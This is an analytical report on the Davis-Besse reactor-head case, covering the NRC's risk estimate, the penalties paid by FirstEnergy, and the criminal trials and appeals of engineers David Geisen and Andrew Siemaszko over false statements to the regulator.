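### Was the risk within the NRC's own limits?

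Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets limits on how much a change at a plant may add to the yearly risk of core damage. The NRC would generally consider a change that added less than 1 in a million, want more analysis if it added between 1 and 10 in a million, and generally refuse it if it added more than 10 in a million. The NRC estimated the added risk at Davis-Besse at 54 in a million, which was more than five times the upper limit and would have roughly doubled the plant's normal risk.

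In 2004 the NRC told GAO that 54 in a million was only an intermediate figure. The plant would face the extra risk for seven weeks, so the agency counted the added risk as zero for the rest of the year and averaged it over the full year. This gave about 5 in a million per year, which was inside the middle band.

GAO's consultants compared averaging the risk over time to a driver who goes 100 miles an hour for a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage otherwise, and claims an average speed of 10 miles an hour. They pointed out that the NRC could use the same method to make any risk negligible by spreading it over ten years. GAO found no evidence of the averaging in NRC records from before February 2004.

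The NRC was right that seven weeks of extra risk are less dangerous than a year of it, but the sensible way to allow for that is to use the probability for the seven weeks and compare it with limits meant for temporary conditions. The consultants found two such limits in industry guidelines. The estimated added risk of 5 in a million was high enough under both to call for further assessment or active steps to manage the risk, and under one of them anything above 10 in a million was unacceptable. The estimate was also ten times a third limit, from the NRC's own guide on equipment outages, but the NRC fairly objected that this limit was meant for a different kind of decision.

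Even on the comparison most favourable to the NRC, the extension was acceptable only with effective measures to reduce the risk, and FirstEnergy's measures were mostly weak. NRC staff acknowledged part of the problem at the time, writing in a status report of 30 November that the risk could exceed the normally accepted guidelines, though they did not think the consequences would amount to an undue risk to the public. The agency was less candid in 2004, when it maintained that the estimate had been within bounds all along.

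### Why the estimate left out corrosion

The calculation covered one route to an accident, in which a crack runs around a nozzle, the nozzle breaks off, coolant escapes through the hole, and the emergency cooling fails. It did not include lengthwise cracks, such as the one in nozzle 3 that led to the cavity.

To include corrosion, the analysts would have needed to model a second sequence of events, in which a lengthwise crack led to the loss of steel and then to a burst lining. Without that sequence, they could not have found the danger by changing the numbers for crack growth or inspections. A proper margin of error would not have revealed it either, because it would have covered only the uncertainty about events already in the model.

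The NRC's later precursor analysis put the risk from the damaged head alone at about 11 times the yearly risk estimated in 2001. Including the defects in the sump and pumps raised it to about 110 times. Nobody knew about those defects in 2001, so the first comparison is a fairer way to judge the agency.

The NRC gave GAO two reasons for leaving out corrosion. Leaks at the six sister reactors had left only small amounts of dry boric acid and had not damaged the heads. NRC staff also understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head at Davis-Besse, and the agency maintained that boric acid leaking onto a clean head does not corrode it.

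GAO replied that a risk model should account for known dangers regardless of what an operator says. The NRC knew of this danger by December 1994, when an internal memorandum concluded that coolant leaking from a crack through a nozzle could corrode the reactor head, but that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the structure. The agency therefore treated it as a future problem, and in 2001 nobody seems to have asked how much of that time had passed.

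The NRC also did not consider newer corrosion test results from the Electric Power Research Institute. An NRC official told the consultants that this was because the institute had not formally submitted the data. The institute replied that it had published the data in 1998 and had not submitted the report because the NRC charged a fee for submitting it.

### How much did FirstEnergy's finances count?

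On 30 December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General reported that a desire to lessen the financial impact of an early shutdown on FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision to let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC disputed this finding. GAO searched the agency's records and found nothing to support or refute the NRC's position.

According to an internal message of 21 November that NIRS published, FirstEnergy's president, Bob Sanders, had told Samuel Collins, the director of the NRC's reactor office, that he did not want an order because idling the plant would have financial impacts. In another of the published messages, an official called it "punitive" to shut plants down at once if they then had to wait a month for inspection equipment. NIRS took this as concern for company profits, but the official may have been making a practical point about equipment. The comment also seems to concern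 the weeks before 31 December, not the extension to February.

Several NRC staff told GAO's consultants about pressure from the industry, Congress and the commissioners to keep plants running, but the consultants could not tell how much it had influenced the outcome. Richard Barrett, an NRC manager, told them that the agency had never considered cost. Under its guidance, the NRC considered the burden on the operator only if the safety problem was significant, and it had decided that this one was not. In its 2014 digest, the NRC said that FirstEnergy had made its request because it wanted to limit workers' exposure to radiation, and did not mention money.

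These documents show that a senior NRC official heard the financial argument about a week before the agency dropped the order, but not that he acted on it. The safety analysis alone does not explain the reversal, since the staff's assessment had not improved and FirstEnergy's measures added little apart from the earlier date. Concern about the company's costs is one likely explanation. Another is reluctance to issue a very rare kind of order to enforce a date that the agency could not justify. A regulator may legitimately weigh costs, but here nobody recorded a comparison of the costs with the risk.

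### Was the decision reasonable on what the NRC had been told?

GAO criticised how the NRC had reached its decision but did not necessarily question the decision itself, given how little information the agency had and that no accident followed. The consultants were harsher. They thought that even a simple check should have alerted staff to the size of the added risk, and that the NRC should have consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts.

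The NRC had a fair case that the danger it was considering, a nozzle breaking off, was not imminent. Cracked nozzles at other plants had been well short of failing, and even the staff who objected did not claim that one was about to break off at Davis-Besse. The 2002 inspection supported this, since the only crack running around a nozzle had not gone through the wall.

The case for tolerating a probable leak was much weaker. FirstEnergy said in October that it had been unable to see 24 nozzles in 2000 because of boric acid, and both the company and the NRC thought leaks were likely. The ban on leakage through the pressure boundary applied regardless of how soon a nozzle might break off. Given what it had been told, the NRC made a reasonable forecast about broken nozzles, but it had no good reason to set aside whether the plant was complying with its licence.

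The NRC also defended its process, telling GAO that its guidance was sufficient in the vast majority of cases and that in unusual ones its most senior managers decided after consulting experts. This defense is less convincing because the people involved did not agree on the basis for the decision. One official told GAO that he had wanted the order because the data were too poor to show that a nozzle failure was unlikely. Others accepted the February date largely because of the risk estimate, and another ignored the estimate. Sheron described the estimate as a "calibration point" that mattered only if the number was wildly extreme.

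### Would true answers have changed it?

In its reply to GAO, the NRC cited its task force's view that with accurate information the agency might have found the leaks and the corrosion a few months sooner.

A true description of the head might not have changed the NRC's decision. NRC staff already thought the plant was leaking and distrusted the 1998 and 2000 inspections. They also saw boric acid mainly as something that hid leaks, so they might not have thought of corrosion even if the head had been described to them accurately. The photographs from 2000 had not alarmed the resident inspectors. Jack Strosnider, a senior NRC engineer, told the consultants that he did not believe anyone at headquarters had asked the resident inspector about the head before the decision.

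GAO's report gives two accounts of how far the NRC relied on the 1996 inspection, the one FirstEnergy had most seriously misdescribed. The consultants understood that the NRC gave no credit in its risk estimate for finding cracks in 1996. GAO's auditors wrote that the NRC did credit that inspection and rejected only the later two. Both accounts could be correct if the NRC used 1996 as the starting date for crack growth without assuming that inspectors would have noticed a leak. In that case, an accurate description of the inspection would have raised the risk estimate, because some cracks could have started growing before 1996.

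The NRC's own explanations give a stronger reason than the risk estimate to think that the truth would have mattered. The agency told GAO that it had relied on what FirstEnergy said about repairing leaks and cleaning the head, and its defence for overlooking corrosion assumed that the head was clean. It could not have assumed this if FirstEnergy had shown the whole tape from 2000 and admitted that crews had left thick deposits at the centre. Even staff who thought the acid was harmless would have learned that nobody had properly seen the central nozzles for years. The NRC had already written the order, and three people objected to the extension even though they had been given the false account. If FirstEnergy had told the truth, the NRC would probably have issued the order, although its demand for direct proof of a leak makes this less than certain.

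A shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion, as the NRC pointed out, and would not have saved the reactor head. At FirstEnergy's estimated rate of two inches a year, the cavity grew by only about a quarter of an inch in the seven weeks the company gained. But during those weeks the plant was running at full pressure with a hole in its reactor head that nobody knew about.

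## Who was punished, and how heavily?

FirstEnergy paid $33.45 million in two penalties. Two of its engineers received probation and fines of a few thousand dollars each, and prosecutors charged none of its executives.

| Who | Body and date | Legal basis | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | NRC, 21 April 2005 | Breaches of the plant's licence and NRC rules | $5.45 million | Company paid in full |
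| FirstEnergy | Justice Department, 20 January 2006 | Deferred prosecution agreement over false statements | $28 million | No prosecution |
| David Geisen | Federal court, 1 May 2008 | Section 1001, three of five counts | Four months' home confinement, three years' probation, 200 hours' community service, $7,500 fine | Appeals court upheld the convictions |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Federal court, 6 February 2009 | Section 1001, three counts | Three years' probation, $4,500 fine | Appeals court upheld the convictions |
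| Rodney Cook | Federal court, October 2007 | Section 1001 | None | Jury acquitted him |
| Prasoon Goyal and three other employees | Justice Department | Deferred prosecution agreements | No sentence | Goyal testified at Geisen's trial |
| Siemaszko | NRC, 21 April 2005 | Deliberately inaccurate information | Five-year ban | Settlement kept the ban until April 2010 |
| Geisen | NRC, 4 January 2006 | Deliberately inaccurate information | Five-year ban | Licensing board set it aside |
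| Dale Miller and Steven Moffitt | NRC, January 2006 | Deliberately inaccurate information | Five-year bans | Both men settled in autumn 2006 |

### The NRC's fine

The NRC's investigators finished their work in August 2003 and concluded that the company's violations were wilful. The agency passed their report to the Justice Department, but it did not wait for the prosecutors to finish. In the NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), a notice of violation sent to the company, it cited nine violations and fined FirstEnergy for five of them:

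| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor from 18 May 2000 to 16 February 2002 with a leak through the pressure boundary | $5,000,000 |
| Recording in 2000 that crews had cleaned the head and staff had inspected it, when they had done only part of it | $110,000 |
| Closing three condition reports on the acid without finding its source | $110,000 |
| Restarting in 2000 without the cleaning and inspection that the corrosion procedure required | $110,000 |
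| Giving inaccurate and incomplete answers in the letters of 4 September and 17 October 2001 | $120,000 |

The false letters accounted for only about 2 per cent of the total fine. The NRC's formula doubled the basic fine for this violation to $240,000 because FirstEnergy had earned no credit for finding or correcting it, but a cap of $120,000 per violation per day halved that amount. The letters mattered somewhat more than their share of the fine suggests, because the NRC also wrote that they had made the leak violation more serious.

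The NRC could have fined FirstEnergy about $75 million for the leak by charging the legal maximum for each day of operation. That is 15 times the fine it chose. The NRC explained that it fined companies to deter violations, not to punish them. It weighed what FirstEnergy had gained by running the plant against what the long shutdown had cost the company, in effect treating the shutdown as part of the penalty.

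In *Reply to a Notice of Violation*, FirstEnergy's president, Gary Leidich (2005), told the NRC on 14 September that the company would pay the fine in full. He admitted that it had run the plant with a leak and that its cleaning records were misleading, but he denied the violation over the two letters. He argued that the company's replies to the bulletin were accurate when taken together, and that any misleading ones were "a product of communication by committee" for which no particular individual was to blame. He also argued that the NRC had not been misled, citing the agency's own assessment of December 2002. He did not respond to the finding that the violations were wilful, saying that it appeared only in the covering letter.

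### What FirstEnergy admitted

Eight weeks later, on 9 November 2005, FirstEnergy's board approved a settlement with the Department of Justice that contradicted Leidich's denial. In it, the company admitted that the government "can prove" that employees acting on its behalf knowingly made false representations to the NRC between 3 September and 28 November 2001.

That wording is not quite a confession, but FirstEnergy also accepted a statement of facts as true, including that four of its letters contained false statements. Prosecutors could use the statement of facts as evidence if the company broke the agreement. FirstEnergy promised not to contradict it. If anyone speaking for the company did, FirstEnergy had 48 hours after being notified to repudiate the remark in writing.

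FirstEnergy did not plead guilty, so it was not convicted. In the statement of facts, it named no employee and did not admit that any executive knew the letters were false or that anyone knew about the cavity. The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*, an Associated Press story, overstated the admission by reporting that the company had acknowledged covering up the damage. The false statements were about inspections and cleaning, and FirstEnergy made them months before workers found the cavity.

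The agreement mostly required the company to help the investigators. The company had to disclose everything it knew about the conduct of its current and former employees, hand over its summaries of witness interviews, and support requests to share grand jury material with the NRC. The agreement did not provide for an outside monitor. It expired on 31 December 2006, ten months before the first verdict.

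### Where the $28 million went

The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the press release announcing the agreement, describes the money as "penalties, restitution, and community service projects". The agreement itself sets aside nothing for restitution. FirstEnergy paid $23.65 million to the US Treasury and the remaining $4.35 million to projects in northern Ohio:

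- $1.35 million for wetlands and a visitor centre at the Ottawa National Wildlife Refuge
- $1 million for a trail in the Cuyahoga Valley National Park
- $1 million for energy-efficient homes built by the charity Habitat for Humanity
- $500,000 for emergency communications in Ottawa County
- $500,000 for the University of Toledo's engineering college

The company could not deduct any of the $28 million from its taxes or recover it from customers through electricity rates. Whenever it publicised the projects, it had to state that it was paying for them under an agreement with prosecutors.

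Press reports called both of FirstEnergy's penalties records. The $5.45 million was the largest fine the NRC had ever proposed. The previous record was $2.1 million, against the operators of the Millstone plant in Connecticut in 1997, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Nuclear plant gets record fine*. The $28 million was the largest penalty of any kind in the US nuclear industry, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying*. On the day of the settlement, the NRC (2006) still correctly described the $5.45 million as the largest fine in its history, since the $28 million came from a different agency. Both records are as of January 2006.

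Prosecutors gave two reasons for settling. David Uhlmann, who led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, said that the company's culture had changed greatly in four years. Greg White, the US Attorney for northern Ohio, said that the company was being punished even without charges and that "corporations don't go to prison." The agreement did, however, spare FirstEnergy a possible conviction, since companies can be convicted of crimes.

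### The engineers

Geisen and Siemaszko each faced five counts, and Cook faced four. Each man risked up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

Geisen rejected a deferred prosecution agreement before his indictment and so gave up a chance to avoid trial, according to the appeals court's opinion, which the NRC filed in its case against him. His lawyer said he had refused because he had done nothing wrong. Goyal accepted such an agreement, although he had signed the first serial letter while believing that it misrepresented the inspections. Who ended up with a criminal record therefore depended partly on who accepted the prosecutors' offer.

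The jury convicted Geisen of concealing the condition of the head and of using false documents, including the photo captions he had written. At his sentencing, the judge also barred him from working for any NRC licence holder during his probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

A jury convicted Siemaszko on 26 August 2008. According to the Department of Justice's *Former FENOC Employee Convicted for Concealing Information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2008), the convictions were for concealing the condition of the head, producing the false table of nozzle inspections, and causing a false risk assessment based on that table to be sent to the NRC.

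Both men lost far more from being kept out of the industry than from their fines. After leaving Davis-Besse, Geisen found work at the Kewaunee nuclear plant in Wisconsin, but the NRC's ban ended that job in January 2006. The agency's licensing board later overturned the ban because the evidence did not show that he knew his information was false. By then he was on probation, and a judge had barred him from the industry until about May 2011, a few months longer than the NRC's ban would have lasted.

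Siemaszko's ban ended in April 2010 under a settlement with the agency. An official noted in the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* (2009) that he would have been out of the industry for almost eight years by then. Under the terms of his probation, he needed his probation officer's approval to work in the industry until February 2012.

The NRC acted against five people in all. The fifth was Goyal, who received a one-year ban in January 2006. The NRC's digest dates the bans on Miller and Moffitt to April 2005, apparently by mistake. The agency's press release from that month, *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), names only Siemaszko and mentions possible action against others, and the Toledo Blade reported two more five-year bans in January 2006.

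Siemaszko's supporters saw him as a scapegoat. In 2000 he had tried to delay the restart until the reactor head was clean, and he said that managers had rejected his requests to clean it. After the verdict his lawyer, Billie Pirner Garde, warned that nuclear workers would now be less likely to raise safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *Jury* (2008). The jury convicted him for what he told the NRC in 2001, not for his complaints in 2000. But Garde's concern has some merit, because an engineer who reports a fault in writing also creates evidence that he knew about it.

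### The people above them

Moffitt, Geisen's supervisor, was the most senior person sanctioned individually. White said the grand jury had looked at other people, but that there was not enough evidence to indict officials higher up in the company.

FirstEnergy could be liable for what its employees knowingly did on its behalf, but the way it prepared its letters made its executives much harder to convict. Prosecutors had to prove that a person knew a statement was false, and Goyal's doubts had apparently never reached Campbell, the vice president who was to swear to the letters, relying on employees' signatures.

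Senior managers left, and by April 2005 FirstEnergy had a new president, Leidich. A new vice president was in charge of the plant. Leidich told the NRC that FirstEnergy had made "sweeping changes in management staff", which he presented as part of the company's recovery and not as punishment for the letters.

Dennis Kucinich, a Democratic congressman from Cleveland, said that those at the highest level of the company should be held accountable. He called the $28 million penalty "a slap on the wrist" worth less than 1 per cent of the utility's 2004 profit. He understated the percentage, as the penalty was about 3 per cent of the parent company's net income of $878 million that year.

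Nobody at the NRC faced discipline either. Martin Virgilio, a deputy executive director, said there was no need because FirstEnergy had not been forthright with the agency. That explains why the NRC lacked some of the facts, but not why it kept no record of the meeting at which it dropped the shutdown order.

### The penalty and the shutdown

The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $605 million, according to the Toledo Blade, or 18 times the two penalties combined. That figure covers the new reactor head, other modifications and replacement power. The penalties amounted to about two weeks of the parent company's profit in 2005. Its annual report for that year, enclosed with FirstEnergy's *Retrospective Premium Guarantee* (2006), shows that they reduced earnings by 10 cents a share, to $2.62.

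Shareholders also sued the parent company, but it is unclear whether the suit was over Davis-Besse. The annual report lists a class-action settlement that cost 3 cents a share in 2004, roughly $10 million, but does not identify the case.

The shutdown gave other operators a strong reason to keep their reactor heads clean, but a much weaker reason to tell the NRC the truth. Even if FirstEnergy had answered honestly in its letters and shut the reactor down on 31 December, it would not have saved the reactor head, and it would still have had to pay most of the $605 million.

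Sue Ellen Wooldridge, the assistant attorney general who announced the agreement, said the $28 million penalty reflected the revenue that FirstEnergy had gained by misleading the NRC. The Justice Department did not publish a calculation, but at full power the plant would have produced about a million megawatt-hours in the seven extra weeks it ran, so the penalty comes to about $28 per megawatt-hour. That is a plausible wholesale price, so the penalty may have recovered the revenue from those weeks and added little or nothing. FirstEnergy probably gained less than that revenue, though, because the plant had to shut down for refuelling that spring anyway.

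A penalty equal to the gain deters only a company that is sure to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain to make lying unprofitable on average. FirstEnergy's chance of being caught was probably low. The Justice Department traced the investigation to the discovery of the cavity, which led the NRC to examine the plant's answers to the bulletin. If workers had found only cracked nozzles in 2002, as operators had at the other plants of the same make, the NRC might never have studied the tapes.

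## Did the convicted engineers know their statements were false?

At his trial, Geisen admitted giving the NRC false information but denied knowing it was false or meaning to deceive anyone. If the jury had thought his denial might be true, it would have had to acquit him. Siemaszko, whose trial came ten months later, also denied any intent to deceive. The evidence against Siemaszko was stronger because he had run the 2000 inspection and studied the tapes, while Geisen mostly passed on what other people had found.

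### What Geisen had been told

Geisen supervised about 30 engineers in five groups and was responsible for the plant's design. Prosecutors used documents and testimony to show what he had learned before the first letter went to the NRC on 4 September 2001. The most important items, from Cruden and colleagues and from the appeals court's opinion in the NRC's file, were these:

- **April 2000:** He lifted the hold on restart, which Siemaszko had placed in a report describing "lava-like" acid on the head.
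- **September 2000:** He attended the meeting that again put off cutting larger openings around the head.
- **December 2000:** Goyal emailed him and others that the deposits at Oconee had been very small, so a good inspection needed a clean head.
- **January 2001:** Goyal sent them a report urging that "head cleaning during outages should be a top priority".
- **June 2001:** He approved the memorandum acknowledging that acid had prevented a detailed inspection in 2000.
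- **11 August 2001:** Goyal emailed him and others that workers could not clean the head through the existing holes, and that Siemaszko wanted three large ones.

This is good evidence that Geisen knew the September letter was misleading, because in it FirstEnergy described no real obstacle to inspection. It is weaker evidence that he knew the most important claim from mid-October onward was false, namely that staff had seen 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996. Geisen had not taken part in that inspection, and none of these items showed how many nozzles it had covered. They did give him reason to doubt the claim, because the holes had been just as small in 1996.

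Prosecutors relied mainly on the tapes to show that Geisen knew the truth about the 1996 inspection. John Martin, who had interviewed Geisen in 2002, testified from his handwritten notes that Geisen said he had watched them in August 2001. The appeals court called Martin a former NRC investigator, but government lawyers later attributed the same admission to an interview with a company investigator. An NRC investigator also testified that Geisen had admitted viewing portions of all three tapes by early October. Anyone who played the 1996 tape with the sound on could have heard Goyal's narration, which FirstEnergy told the NRC did not exist. A viewer would have needed longer to notice that the tape did not show 18 of the nozzles.

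Geisen also told an investigator that sometime after 11 October he had read a report by Greg Gibbs, a consultant, describing "boric acid deposits of considerable depth" left on the head. The date he read it is uncertain, but if it was before 30 October, he knew when he approved that day's letters that the head was not clean.

### Geisen's defence

Geisen said he had relied in good faith on people with first-hand knowledge, chiefly Siemaszko. He denied watching the tapes before showing them to NRC staff on 8 November. He said he had stopped at Siemaszko's desk only once during the review, to ask how Siemaszko could tell that acid had come from a flange.

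Geisen's behaviour on 8 November gives this account some support. He could not explain what the tapes showed, and he testified that this frustrated him enough to arrange for Siemaszko to go through them with the NRC six days later. If he had been trying to hide the tapes' contents, it would have been risky to have someone who could explain them better show them to the agency. Hiser, who watched the excerpts for the NRC, testified that he had "no idea" whether Geisen had meant to skip the worst parts.

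In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, a later filing, his lawyers O'Toole, Hibey and colleagues also argued that prosecutors had offered no motive for him to lie except a wish to help his employer, which could be said of almost any employee. That motive does prove little, but prosecutors did not need to show personal gain.

The weakest point in Geisen's account was that he had apparently relied little on Siemaszko in practice. He said the slide of 11 October came from Siemaszko's review, but acknowledged that Siemaszko had not finished his table by then. He did not recall discussing the figure of 65 nozzles with Siemaszko face to face. He wrote the photo captions from memories of earlier conversations, without asking anyone who had carried out the inspections. This left him with less basis for the assurances he gave the NRC.

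### When ignorance counts as knowledge

At the end of the trial, the government asked the judge to instruct the jury on deliberate ignorance, and he agreed. Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's reply to Geisen's Supreme Court petition, reproduced the wording. "No one can avoid responsibility for a crime by deliberately ignoring the obvious," the judge told the jurors. To convict on this theory, they had to find two things beyond reasonable doubt:

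1. Geisen was aware of a high probability that the submissions and presentations contained false statements or concealed material facts.
2. He deliberately closed his eyes to what was obvious.

The judge also told the jurors that they had to find an intent to deceive, that "carelessness, or negligence, or foolishness" was not enough, and that good faith was a complete defence.

The table applies these distinctions to the claim about 1996.

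| State of mind | What Geisen would have been thinking | Enough for a conviction, if he meant to deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Staff did not see 65 nozzles | Yes |
| Deliberate ignorance | They very probably did not, and I will avoid finding out | Yes |
| Recklessness | They may not have, but I will say so anyway | No |
| Negligence | They did (although a careful manager would have checked) | No |

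The hardest distinction is between deliberate ignorance and recklessness, because in both cases a person has doubts and fails to check. They differ in how strong the doubts are and why the person doesn't check, and jurors usually have to infer both from behaviour. Katyal and colleagues argued that someone aware of a high probability that something is true effectively believes it, which goes beyond disregarding a risk.

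Geisen's lawyers feared that jurors would miss these distinctions. He had admitted on the stand that he did a poor job of confirming his statements, so there was plenty of evidence of negligence. A juror who thought he had been a bad manager might have taken the instruction as permission to convict him for that.

### A divided verdict

The jury received the case on 23 October 2007 and at first could agree on only some of the counts against Geisen. The judge gave an Allen charge, an instruction that urges a divided jury to keep trying to reach a verdict. On 30 October the jury convicted him on three counts and acquitted him on two.

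The jury acquitted Geisen on the second count, which concerned the letter of 17 October, but convicted him on the third, which concerned one of the letters of 30 October. The verdict is difficult to explain because he had signed off both letters and the indictment listed the same five false statements for each. Perhaps the jurors thought he had learned the truth in the 13 days between the letters, during which he read Gibbs's report. They may also have compromised. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether they found that he knew the truth or that he avoided learning it.

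The trial judge, David Katz, refused to acquit Geisen or order a new trial. He called it "a close case" but thought a reasonable jury could have found knowledge and intent from the evidence as a whole, including Geisen's own testimony.

### Why the appeals court upheld the convictions

On 15 July 2010, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the deliberate ignorance instruction because Judge Katz had used the circuit's standard wording and had warned the jury against convicting for negligence. The court also found enough evidence to justify the instruction. Geisen had vouched for inspections without confirming the facts, despite knowing about the acid and the poor access, and he knew that his managers wanted to keep the plant running.

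The court added that a mistake in giving the deliberate-ignorance instruction would have been harmless. Under its precedent, it had to presume that the jurors followed the instructions. If there had been no evidence of deliberate ignorance, they would therefore have rejected that theory and must have convicted Geisen for actual knowledge. This reasoning does not answer the defence's objection that jurors might misapply the instruction and convict for negligence.

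The court ruled that the jury was entitled to convict Geisen, but it did not decide for itself whether he knew his statements were false. It asked only whether any rational juror could have found that he actually knew. It had to resolve every conflict in the testimony in the government's favour, so it took Martin's notes as accurate and disregarded Geisen's denial. One knowingly false statement was enough to sustain each count. The court thought the case was perhaps strongest on the photo captions, because Geisen had written them himself.

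### The offer the jury never heard about

Judge Merritt, one of the three appeals judges, accepted that the evidence was sufficient but would have ordered a new trial. Geisen had refused a deferred prosecution agreement that would have required him to admit that he "knowingly and deliberately" caused false statements. Judge Katz did not let him tell the jury about the offer or his refusal, although four prosecution witnesses (Goyal, Moffitt, and two other employees, Dale Miller and Dale Wuokko) had testified about their own dealings with prosecutors.

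Merritt thought jurors could have seen Geisen's refusal of the offer as a sign of innocence, because an innocent person is more likely than a guilty one to refuse such an offer. He also thought the offer suggested that prosecutors did not consider Geisen more culpable than the others. Because the evidence was excluded, jurors may have assumed that prosecutors did consider him more culpable.

The majority replied that people refuse agreements to defer charges for many reasons. The required admission could end a career in the nuclear industry, and exploring Geisen's motives would have led to questions about his lawyer's advice. Such an agreement also gives less protection than full immunity, so refusing one is weaker evidence of innocence.

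That reasonably answers Merritt's point about innocence, but not his point about culpability, which did not depend on why Geisen refused. But Merritt may have overstated how similar the offers were. Cruden and colleagues wrote that only Goyal had an agreement and that the other three testified without one. Even so, the jury heard Moffitt describe his relief when prosecutors stopped treating him as a target, and heard nothing comparable about Geisen.

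### The petition to the Supreme Court

Geisen petitioned the Supreme Court in December 2010. His lawyers wanted judges to give the deliberate ignorance instruction only when there was evidence that a defendant had avoided the truth to escape prosecution. They also asked the Court to reject the Sixth Circuit's rule on harmless mistakes. They argued that lower courts disagreed on both questions and that the answers affected thousands of middle managers who deal with government officials every day.

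Katyal and colleagues replied that there was no disagreement over motive, because the three courts Geisen cited had all approved the instruction without looking for direct evidence of motive. They argued that a person who stays ignorant to obtain a particular decision from a regulator acts just as wilfully as one who does so to prepare a defence. This seems right, since the regulator is equally misled in both cases.

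The defence had a better argument about harmless error. Some courts had treated an unjustified jury instruction as harmless only if the evidence of actual knowledge was overwhelming. The government's lawyers answered that those courts were abandoning this approach, that the Supreme Court had already declined four petitions on this question, and that the evidence against Geisen was overwhelming anyway. O'Toole and colleagues pointed out that the last claim is hard to reconcile with Judge Katz's remark.

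The Supreme Court did not take the case, and the convictions stood.

### The NRC's own judges

Geisen had meanwhile challenged his five-year ban before the NRC's licensing board, a panel of administrative judges, which ruled for him on 28 August 2009 in decision LBP-09-24. According to O'Toole and colleagues, the board found that he had not actually known his statements were false, and it refused to accept deliberate ignorance as a substitute for knowledge. It applied the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

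The NRC's staff had wanted the board to treat the criminal conviction as settling the matter. After losing, they asked the commissioners on 21 September 2009 to review the decision. The review was still pending when the appeals court ruled the following July, and the two sides then argued over what Geisen could tell the commissioners about that ruling. In March 2011 his lawyers were still citing the board's finding as the NRC's own, which suggests the commissioners had not overturned it. The ban would have expired that January anyway.

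The difference in the legal test explains the two results better than the difference in the standard of proof. The jury could convict Geisen without finding that he knew the truth, while the board required actual knowledge. If the jurors relied on deliberate ignorance, their verdict does not contradict the board's finding that he lacked actual knowledge. The difference in the standard of proof makes the results harder to reconcile, because the case against him should have been easier to prove before the board.

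If the jurors instead found actual knowledge, the two bodies disagreed about the evidence, including whether to believe Geisen. That would not be surprising, since the trial judge considered the case close. The appeals court did not settle the disagreement, because it did not weigh the evidence itself. O'Toole and colleagues went too far in claiming that Geisen lost in court only because of the deliberate ignorance instruction, since the jury's reasoning is unknown.

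### Siemaszko, accused and whistleblower

Siemaszko's supporters saw him as a scapegoat. They could point out that he had placed a hold on the restart in 2000 and requested three large openings in August 2001. After FirstEnergy dismissed him, he filed a whistleblower complaint against the company.

His lawyers made a different case in court, arguing that other people had changed his work and that any errors of his own were honest. Judge Gibbons, who also wrote the majority opinion in Geisen's appeal, set out evidence from which a jury could reject each of his main arguments:

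| Siemaszko's argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues altered his text for the September letter without his final review | His first draft already claimed that staff had inspected 95 per cent of the nozzles in 2000. On 27 August Cook sent him a version that matched the final letter in every important respect |
| Geisen and Miller dictated the footnote about 1996 | Goyal had reminded him that he had not seen every nozzle. The wording then changed from "100% of nozzles" to "the entire RPV head", which was also false |
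| He could not match the 1996 pictures to particular nozzles | He had asked Goyal about the stud numbers on the tape, and he owned a map that showed them |
| He signed off the October letter before it was final | Some of the false statements were already in his own draft |
| He had no part in the letter of 1 November | Its author, Kendall Byrd, had taken the claim about 1996 from his table |

Siemaszko also argued that the charged letters had not mattered, because the NRC made its decision after a later letter dated 30 November. The court replied that a false statement is material if it could influence an agency, whether or not it does. In any case, the NRC had cited all the letters.

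Another suspicious entry in the table of nozzles listed ten nozzles as seen but not recorded in the 1998 inspection. Mainhardt, who had run that inspection, could not remember leaving any of it unrecorded, and he testified that Siemaszko had never asked him about it.

Siemaszko's own remarks after the cavity was found were probably more damaging. Mainhardt testified that when he asked Siemaszko why he had said the head was completely clean in 2000, Siemaszko replied, "I just told you that so you wouldn't bother me anymore." Siemaszko also worried that the NRC would count the nozzles on the tapes. Goyal described a telephone call in October 2002 in which Siemaszko proposed saying that Goyal had inspected 60 per cent of the head and Siemaszko the other 40, because "Licensing wanted 100 percent".

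Siemaszko's whistleblower complaint also produced evidence against him. Eric Calhoun, the federal investigator who handled it, asked him about FirstEnergy's allegation that he had given the NRC inaccurate or misleading information. Siemaszko said it was true. When Calhoun asked why, he said he was "a hero in the eyes of the company" and had received a $1,000 bonus, and he indicated that others had played a larger part. Calhoun was surprised, because the admission defeated the complaint. The "hero" remark may partly have concerned the cleaning in 2000, for which an industry magazine had congratulated him, but he had clearly admitted that the allegation was true. The trial judge called the testimony of Goyal and Calhoun "damning".

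Siemaszko's warnings were genuine, but they did not help him legally, because they showed that he understood why a dirty head could not be inspected properly. Pressure over the NRC's deadline does not fully explain what he wrote either, since he produced the 95 per cent figure by early August, about seven weeks before the NRC call that alarmed the plant's managers. His defenders have a stronger case that he was treated unfairly, because managers let the plant restart in 2000 despite his hold and the following year had him account for a head that was still dirty.

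### Who knew, when many people wrote the letters?

Siemaszko, Miller, Cook, Byrd and Geisen all handled the false claim about 1996. Goyal, who had carried out that inspection, knew it was incomplete.

Geisen complained that prosecutors were treating him as if he knew everything FirstEnergy knew. The appeals court upheld his convictions based on what he personally had read, approved, watched or failed to check, not on what the company knew. Prosecutors therefore could not use Goyal's knowledge to prove that Geisen's presentation was knowingly false.

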